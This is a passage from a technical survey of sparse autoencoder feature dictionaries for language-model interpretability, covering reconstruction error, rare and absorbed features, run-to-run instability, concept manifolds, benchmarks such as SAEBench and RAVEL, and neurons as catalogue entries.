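Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 dictionaries that includes a term that does not shrink as the number of features grows. With 32 active features per token, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 36% for one million features and 30% for 16 million. As the number of features grows without limit, the share levels off at about 20%, or about 18% with 128 active features. An infinitely wide dictionary could in principle be perfect, so these limits are only a forecast for SAEs trained in the usual way. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may come from noise or from other structure that sparse features do not fit.

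Another idea is to keep the dictionary and improve the encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the usual single-step encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features for each activation. This lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. So although a poor encoder can cause nonlinear error, it does not seem to be the main cause. Predicting the error from the preceding layer's dictionaries worked slightly better, but accounted for only 6% to 10% of the total error.

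### Training on one subject

A concept that is rare in general text may be common in a specialist collection, so a small dictionary trained only on that collection could have room for it. Muhamed and colleagues started with about 9,000 tokens of physics papers and used a search tool to find 13.9 million similar tokens in a large web collection. They continued training an existing dictionary for Gemma 2B on this text. The new version had features for many more of the rare physics terms than a version given the same extra training on the whole web collection.

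They also changed the loss to give more weight to the texts that the dictionary reproduces worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss)).

If two texts have losses of 1 and 3, their ordinary average is 2. Their tilted loss is about 2.7 when t = 2, and it approaches the larger loss, 3, as t grows. Using the tilted loss improved the coverage of rare concepts, but the features became broader and gave less precise control over the model.

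O'Neill and colleagues tried the same approach on medicine. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, some 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same models. The medical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity tested, and damaged the model's predictions less. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope features shown for comparison include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". The remaining error was smaller and less linear, as one would expect if the medical dictionaries had learned most of the medical features that the Gemma Scope dictionaries missed.

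Gemma Scope was at a disadvantage here because its developers had trained it to cover everything. The medical text was also mostly exam questions, so it provides little evidence about how the model represents a conversation with a patient. The larger difficulty for a catalogue is that somebody has to choose the subject. That is much less demanding than naming each concept, and a team worried about chemical weapons could reasonably train a dictionary on chemistry. But this approach would not reveal dangerous knowledge in a field nobody had thought to examine. One could train a separate dictionary for each of several hundred subjects and combine them, but the result would contain a great many duplicate features.

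### Correcting for rarity

BeFOND, a method that Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, deals with rare features more directly. It divides out the effect of a feature's frequency when it updates the dictionary. In the idealised case their proof covers, it learns rare and common features at the same rate.

BeFOND also has no encoder. It estimates which features are present and revises the estimates several times, so that a feature which already accounts for part of the activation lowers the estimates for features that overlap with it. The three directions at 120 degrees show why repetition helps. When two concepts are present, the first reading recovers half the strength of each, and reading what is left over adds another ¼ to each. Further rounds bring both strengths closer to 1. A concept on its own is read correctly the first time. Engels and colleagues gained little by improving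 the encoder of a finished dictionary, but BeFOND also revises its estimates during training, so the revisions affect which directions it learns.

On artificial data with 16,384 known features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter better than every other method tested. Vafaii and colleagues then trained dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and checked how accurately the best single feature identified each of many labelled concepts. With 524,288 features, BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy. The best of the ordinary SAEs they trained on the same 50 million tokens reached 77.4%, as did a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion. Going from 16,384 features to 524,288 raised BeFOND's accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary SAEs.

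These gains are small, and the method needs more compute because it repeats its estimates. The test on Gemma also used concepts that people had already labelled, so it doesn't show that BeFOND finds rare knowledge in a real language model. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would have come up only about five times in BeFOND's training text.

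## Whether the features are the model's own concepts

Two teams that used sparse autoencoders to catalogue the same model would often get different lists, although the lists ought to be roughly the same. This is because the features depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity, and even on the random numbers from which training starts. Some of these differences are only about how to count. If one dictionary has a single feature for words beginning with L and another has separate features for "L" and "l", neither is wrong about the model. Other differences concern the model itself, such as whether it represents dates as separate items or as positions on a continuous scale, and experiments should be able to settle those.

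### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when specific features in a larger dictionary replace a general one, as in the earlier example of punctuation marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of words, where anyone can check the right answer. One Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has separate features for capital and lowercase L. To count such splits, the researchers trained a probe on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They recorded a split whenever adding a feature raised the probe's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03. A different cutoff would give a different number of splits, but a reader could still find everything the model represents about the letter L.

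Absorption, which made the feature for female names miss "Lily", is worse because the general feature still looks correct. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not respond to "short", which has its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature points only slightly towards "starts with S", but the feature is about five times as active on this word as the general feature usually is, so it supplies a similar amount of information about the first letter. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. Switching it off had almost no effect if the researchers had already removed its "starts with S" component.

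The cause is the sparsity penalty, which favours a combined entry here just as it does for "red triangle". Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is p + c. A dictionary containing p and c represents it at a penalty of 2λ, while one containing p and a length-1 entry in the direction of p + c does so at about 1.41λ. If the encoder in the second dictionary uses p − c to detect the general feature, the reading is 1 for an ordinary S-word, whose activation is just p, and 0 for "short". Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second, even though its "starts with S" entry fails to activate on "short".

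Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information. The gap is in the dictionary, since the model itself can spell "short". This is a serious problem for anyone using the catalogue as a detector, because a feature for deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

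### The same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Because features have no natural order, they used a standard algorithm to pair the features of two dictionaries one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

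Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, yet the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

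However, two dictionaries can fail this test completely while describing the same thing. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a plane, a dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart works equally well after all three are rotated by 60 degrees. Each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries would share no features under the 0.7 rule.

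Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that some dictionary features depend on the training run. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered nearly the same region of the activation space each time. In an artificial test with 80 independent directions and 20 confined to a single plane, the dictionaries reliably recovered the 80 but divided the plane differently in each run.

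The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature, and the damage was still far smaller. The unstable features' labels mostly described fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to be in how they divide a region that appears in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature, and GPT-2 is a small model.

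Their results also suggest a remedy. They pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. But stability alone proves little. Dictionaries trained with the older L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK dictionaries at a similar sparsity, with 81% of their features reappearing almost every time. Yet they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionaries.

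### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues offered a more optimistic account, in which models do have a definite set of basic concepts, called atomic features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary of M directions. They proved that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with at most K features. Any smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some activations.

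Real dictionaries are presumably much smaller than M and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues proved what they call the recovery principle. If the sparsity is right, a dictionary of m features recovers the most common atomic features, and a longer run of them as m grows. The theorem guarantees a place to any concept whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the concepts that rank below the m-th, and C is a constant. This is a weak guarantee. If frequency falls with the square of a concept's rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is certain to contain only the 100 or so most common concepts, give or take a constant factor. Under Zipf's law, where frequency falls more slowly, the theorem would promise almost nothing unless the dictionary were nearly complete. Dictionaries did much better than the guarantee in simulations.

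The theory makes three predictions. Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. A general feature that disappears when it splits into specific ones should return alongside them once the dictionary is large enough.

Peng and colleagues explain the last prediction, which is the most surprising, with a model that has concepts for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has room for only one feature for these concepts, it learns a blend that responds to all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature responds to pets in general. With three, it can list pets, dogs and cats separately.

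They tested the predictions on two large embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They used the same 0.7 cutoff as Paulo and Belrose but compared only decoder directions. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, produced directions that overlapped by at most 15% across collections and usually by about 1%.

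For the third prediction, they looked for features matching known hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. On average, the two largest sizes were best at every level of all three hierarchies. The prefix "a" showed the predicted disappearance and return. The table gives the share of inputs with each longer prefix that activated the best feature for "a" in general:

| Features in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
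|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionaries also had more features active at once, 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. This suggests that splitting mostly results from allowing too few active features, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the wrong sparsity produces the wrong features. The test therefore doesn't show that size alone brings general features back.

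These results conflict with Paulo and Belrose's less than the percentages suggest. Searching for 4,096 mostly common features in larger dictionaries is easier than matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features, many of them rare. The theory also guarantees agreement only on common features. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequently active features tended to appear in all their runs. A catalogue might therefore be reliable for a model's common concepts and somewhat arbitrary for its rare ones.

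We don't yet know whether language models have atomic features at all. Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream for future work, and it may be less orderly than an embedding. There is also some evidence against atomic features. If features were a model's true units, one might expect probes trained on them to do better than probes trained on raw activations. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) compared how well the two kinds of probe generalised and how much data they needed. The results were negative, which Engels took as a sign that SAEs do not capture the model's real categories, but they could also mean that those particular dictionaries were poor.

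### Days on a circle

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions, however large the dictionary is. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a multidimensional representation irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features if they varied independently. A circle can't be divided this way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

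The paper found its circles by grouping dictionary features that point in similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. This arrangement is convenient for arithmetic, since adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that both models use their circles for such sums.

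SAEs don't represent these shapes neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined curved arrangements, or manifolds, for concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. Across five SAE designs, they found what they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features overlap. This is an untidy mixture of the ideal arrangement, where a small fixed group of features together spans the whole shape, and an alternative where each feature covers its own stretch. For years, most dictionaries had some features for the decade and others for the final digit, which became active every ten years. All the dictionaries they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't prevent dilution.

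Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds could also explain why dictionaries differ between runs, because the same curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. They tried to recover whole manifolds by grouping features whose activity depends on each other, whether they occur together or exclude one another. Without labels, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by direction, as the earlier paper had done, failed to separate the known manifolds. Their method is still unreliable when features respond to several things, and they describe it as a workaround.

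Peng and colleagues reply that atomic features can produce manifolds too. If neighbouring dates or colours tend to be active together, their combined activations will trace a curve even when the underlying directions are unrelated. On that view, one could list either the curve or the points along it, and the choice would change only the number of entries. The choice would matter more if the model also used the positions between the points.

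The circle that weekdays form in a model's activations is apparently not one of the model's own concepts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations around this circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The space between Monday and Tuesday also doesn't seem to represent the time of day, although earlier work had suggested it might. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by barely a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

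Seven entries would therefore describe the weekdays fairly well if the catalogue also recorded their order. This may not carry over to colours or temperatures, which, unlike weekdays, vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's output changed smoothly when they steered along such manifolds. But they found the same between Wednesday and Thursday, and Gupta and colleagues showed that steering close to the output can look smooth even when steering at an early layer produces steps.

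### General and specific concepts

A catalogue with millions of entries would be easier to use if specific concepts were arranged under general ones. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific features in their largest Gemini dictionary, including chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested such arrangements more strictly, using dictionaries for image models. They linked two features if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. They then checked, among other things, that the specific feature was narrower and that the two features' activations rose and fell together.

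For the image model CLIP, about a third of the features in an ordinary TopK dictionary fitted into a hierarchy, but the hierarchy was mostly two levels deep. Of the six designs, only a Matryoshka design that nests levels of sparsity produced many deeper levels. The design that imposed a hierarchy from the start did worst on meaning, because its supposedly specific features were often no more specific than the general ones above them. Most designs also had a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A threshold for detecting the general concept could then miss the clearest examples of that concept.

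One hierarchy put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". This odd grouping probably reflects how CLIP represents them, because CLIP learned from captions, which use "pool" for both swimming pools and billiard tables, so correcting it would make the catalogue tidier but less accurate.

### Features that are active much of the time

The features that look most like faults of the method may still be the model's own. SAEs are meant to produce rarely active features, but many dictionaries have some that respond to 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of these dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared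 again. This means that dense features come from something in the activations rather than from how the dictionary is trained.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE can't give a feature a negative strength, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The counting rule does matter here, and a catalogue should merge each pair into one entry.

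Some of these quantities have clear functions. Several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, which a model needs all the time. Others favour words with a particular first letter. One of these is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word, and removing it made the model more confident.

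A few pairs in the middle layers are harder to catalogue. The two sides of one pair seemed to mark facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one side or the other and had a language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text to compare against, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works more like a temporary marker for whichever topic is current. If so, its meaning changes from text to text and no fixed label would be correct. The pair might instead represent something very general that nobody has managed to describe.

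## Benchmarks for feature dictionaries

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ in many of their entries, so researchers need a way to tell which is better. Nobody has a true list of the model's concepts to compare them with. Benchmarks therefore use either facts that researchers already know, such as the position in a chess game or the country a city is in, or artificial activations that researchers build from their own list of concepts.

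### Chess positions and facts about cities

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from written lists of moves. The chess model plays a legal move 99.8% of the time. Its training text never shows the board, so it has to infer where the pieces are, and linear probes confirm that it does. The possible piece positions therefore provide a checklist for testing a feature dictionary. For chess, the checklist has 768 items, such as "white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

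The researchers scored dictionaries against the checklist in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 score of the single best feature for detecting each item. Board reconstruction, which is more lenient, uses every feature that is right about some item at least 95% of the time and measures how well these features together recover the positions in new games.

Suppose one feature is active only when there is a white knight on f3 and White has castled, and another only when there is a knight on f3 and White has not castled. If each case accounts for half of the knights on f3, each feature has perfect precision but misses half the knights, so its F1 score is 0.67. Together they find every knight. Something like this probably explains why real dictionaries did much better on reconstruction than on coverage:

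| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The scores also depend on how the researchers wrote the checklist. The models' features tend to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". A checklist organised by colour would probably have given good features low scores if all positions had been included. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions just before White's moves.

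*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether features affect what a model says about cities, Nobel laureates and three other kinds of entity. To test the features for a city's continent, for example, it runs the model on a prompt about Paris but gives those features the values they have for Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The final score averages the success rates on the two kinds of prompt, so it rewards features that control one attribute without changing the others.

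Features from a dictionary for Llama 2 7B scored 48.6% on entities held back for testing and 46.8% on new wordings. Swapping the whole activation, which does not separate the attributes, scored about 40%. The best supervised method, which was trained on examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6% respectively. The dictionary was an early L1 design, and newer ones might do better. A perfect score may also be impossible. Every supervised method had trouble separating a city's country from its language, possibly because the model stores them together.

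### Artificial activations

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true list of features if they generate the data from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at a time on average. Some features are active much more often than others. About two thirds are arranged in trees, where a specific feature can be active only if the more general one above it is, just as an animal can be a poodle only if it is a dog. The standard test uses dictionaries of 4,096 features, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer entries than the model has concepts.

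The test treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. The best design, Matryoshka, had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so the SAEs' lower scores here cannot be due to the hypothesis being only partly true, which people often suggest is why SAEs do badly on real models.

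A matching pursuit SAE picks its features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. On the benchmark, it reconstructed activations better than any other design but was poor at finding the true features. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but the features it learned got worse. It was apparently fitting the data by using accidental overlaps between the features' directions.

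In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a harder test. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These percentages may be too pessimistic because the space is very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/10, compared with 1/28 in SynthSAEBench and less in most language models.

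Nobody knows which artificial data set is closer to a real model, because the number of concepts, their frequencies and their correlations are all guesses. Failing a test on artificial data is therefore more informative than passing one.

### The SAEBench suite

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight tests into a standard suite for dictionaries of real language models:

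| Test | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions that preserve the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Labels that predict when a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | One feature, or a few, that can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | General features without gaps |
| RAVEL | Features that change one attribute and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | Features that can suppress knowledge of biology but little else |
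| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Features whose removal stops a classifier relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Features whose removal harms the probe for one category but not for others |

In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so it learns to use both. They then switch off the features most related to gender and measure how much better the classifier gets at recognising profession regardless of gender.

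The suite's developers scored more than 200 dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels, despite slightly worse reconstructions. For most other designs, larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and labels but separated concepts less well. Reconstruction scores alone would not have revealed either result.

These conclusions depend on the tests working. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited five of the eight tests, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 sets of labelled examples instead of 5.

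Chanin first checked whether each test gives the same score when repeated, running it five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary and changing only the random numbers. TPP with 50 features switched off averaged 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. The 113-dataset test, using one feature per concept, averaged 0.763, and a difference of 0.004 was enough.

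Chanin then trained four very different dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 features switched off, scores on SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if training made the dictionaries worse. For two of the four dictionaries, SCR scores fell even at the standard setting of 10 features.

The last check used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose true features are known. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on its data and built a perfect one from the true features. At SCR's standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35. TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores had much higher correlations, between 0.48 and 0.87 depending on the task and the number of features used.

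Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and found the 113-dataset test the most reliable of the six. But even that test was unreliable for the small differences researchers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and scored them in 34 ways. Only seven of the scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

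Matryoshka SAEs had led on five tests, two of which were SCR and TPP. The other three results are still evidence in their favor, as is their lead on SynthSAEBench, but the overall case for them is weaker than it first appeared.

### Dictionaries that should fail

A repeatable test can still give a high score to a dictionary that has learned nothing about the model. One way to check for this is to score a dictionary that should fail.

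In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the results. In many cases, labels for the resulting features predicted when the features were active about as well as labels did for the original models. This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "river", and the label "the word river" will be accurate. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance.

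In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, they mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. The label scores did not reflect this difference, so a catalogue of a network that has learned nothing could contain thousands of accurately labelled entries.

The board-game tests don't have this problem, since the dictionary for the untrained chess model scored only 0.01 on reconstruction. The transcript contains the moves but not the position, so a dictionary can recover the position only if the model has worked it out. Heap and colleagues add that language already consists of rare, meaningful units, while useful chess concepts may not be rare in the same way. A good test for language models would likewise use concepts that are not obvious from the words in the input.

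Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one control, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed, and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder was random and fixed. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the controls scored 0.87 on label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

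These controls are less random than they sound. In the third, a feature can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the first, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, and both labels and sparse probing depend only on that. The results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are ones the model itself uses, but they don't show that ordinary dictionaries are meaningless.

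### Counting concepts in satellite images

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, November 2026) shows how misleading a count of matched concepts can be without such a control. It studies AlphaEarth, a model that uses satellite images to describe each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers. The researchers trained dictionaries of 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active per square, and compared the features with published maps of forests, crops, roads and other concepts, sorted into 20 groups.

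Each of AlphaEarth's original 64 numbers typically matched 12 of the 20 groups, while 88% of the features in a Matryoshka dictionary matched at most one. That 88% is weak evidence that the dictionary separated concepts, because 80% of its features matched no group and a control dictionary with random, fixed directions scored 89%.

The result follows almost entirely from sparsity. A feature matched a group if its activation separated squares in that group from other squares with a score of at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of cropland and nowhere else. If we pick one cropland square and one other square, the feature is stronger on the cropland 30% of the time and tied at zero the other 70%. Ties count as half, so the score is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, which just passes. A feature active on less of the cropland fails. The average feature is active on only 1.6%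 of all land, so most features were active too rarely to match any group, whatever they represented.

Benson and colleagues also counted how many classes on the maps had at least one matching feature, using a slightly lower cutoff. This count is closer to what a catalogue needs, but the trained dictionary covered 140 classes, only slightly more than the random one's 129. Reconstruction separated the two much more clearly. The trained dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, and the random one left 22%.

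A larger dictionary also inflates such counts, because more features make a good match by chance more likely. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* therefore subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. It also compares pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checks whether the matched features change accordingly. Larger dictionaries matched more of the annotated concepts but tended to do worse on the second test.

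### Dictionaries against probes

In the chess, RAVEL and SynthSAEBench tests, a method trained on labelled examples beat the dictionary. The same happens in more practical tasks. As Chanin reports, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that ordinary probes beat probes trained on dictionary features even where a dictionary might be expected to help, such as when there were few examples, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related detection task.

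Some studies have found that dictionary features make better classifiers, but this finding depends on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one set of positive results came from experiments with probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from the whole text, much of the dictionaries' apparent advantage disappeared.

Dictionaries have also done poorly at controlling models. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for steering a model into a chosen language, in which a direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one computed from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap.

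In 2025, Peng and others replied that these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong task. If a developer already knows which concept to detect or control and has examples of it, a method trained on those examples should usually perform better. A dictionary is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

This seems right to me, and discovery is the use that matters for a catalogue. But then the dictionaries' main advantage is largely untested, since all the benchmarks described so far score them on concepts researchers already had in mind. Blind audits, in which teams search a model for a flaw that someone has hidden in it, come closer to testing discovery.

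### Whether any benchmark measures completeness

Completeness is the fraction of a model's concepts that have an entry in the dictionary. No benchmark measures this for a real language model. SAEBench uses the word "completeness" differently, to mean that a small group of features captures everything about one chosen concept. It acknowledges that its labelled concepts are a small subset of what a language model represents.

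Coverage of the chessboard can be measured against a known total, but that total includes only the items on the checklist. A dictionary could score 1.0 for piece positions and still have no features for attacking plans or a player's skill. A second checklist covers strategic concepts, such as pins, but the researchers chose these from their own knowledge of chess.

The total number of true features is known for artificial data, but it is not always used in the standard scores. SynthSAEBench averages over the 4,096 features in the dictionary, so the 12,000 or more true features without an entry do not lower the score. Its rarest features are active about once in every 2,000 activations, far more often than features for the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues divided by all the true features, so their 7–43% does measure completeness, but only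 for their own artificial data.

Tests with known concepts can still prove that a dictionary is incomplete, as the search for the boroughs did, but even a perfect score would not prove that it is complete. Labelled examples are easiest to collect for common concepts, which a dictionary is also most likely to contain, so the scores probably overstate how much of a model's rarer knowledge the dictionary covers.

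## Individual neurons as catalogue entries

Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, but its neurons are easy to count. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. A catalogue with one entry for each neuron would have a fixed length, and two teams cataloguing the same model would start from the same list, even if they disagreed about dictionary width or sparsity.

Such a catalogue would also have no reconstruction error. In most current language models, a neuron computes

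a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Here x is the vector entering the MLP block, and g, u and w are weights from the model's own training. SiLU(t) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to 0 when t is very negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, the gate is open and a is about −5.3. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is almost shut and a is only about 0.2. The block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so nothing is left over. Because a can be positive or negative, a neuron can push the stream along w or in the opposite direction. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles, and each pole may need its own entry.

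A complete list of neurons still leaves out some concepts. If a model represents a London borough only through a combination of neurons, the borough has no entry of its own. The list also leaves out what the attention part of each layer adds to the stream. Each entry needs a correct name too, and until recently most researchers doubted that many neurons could have one.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

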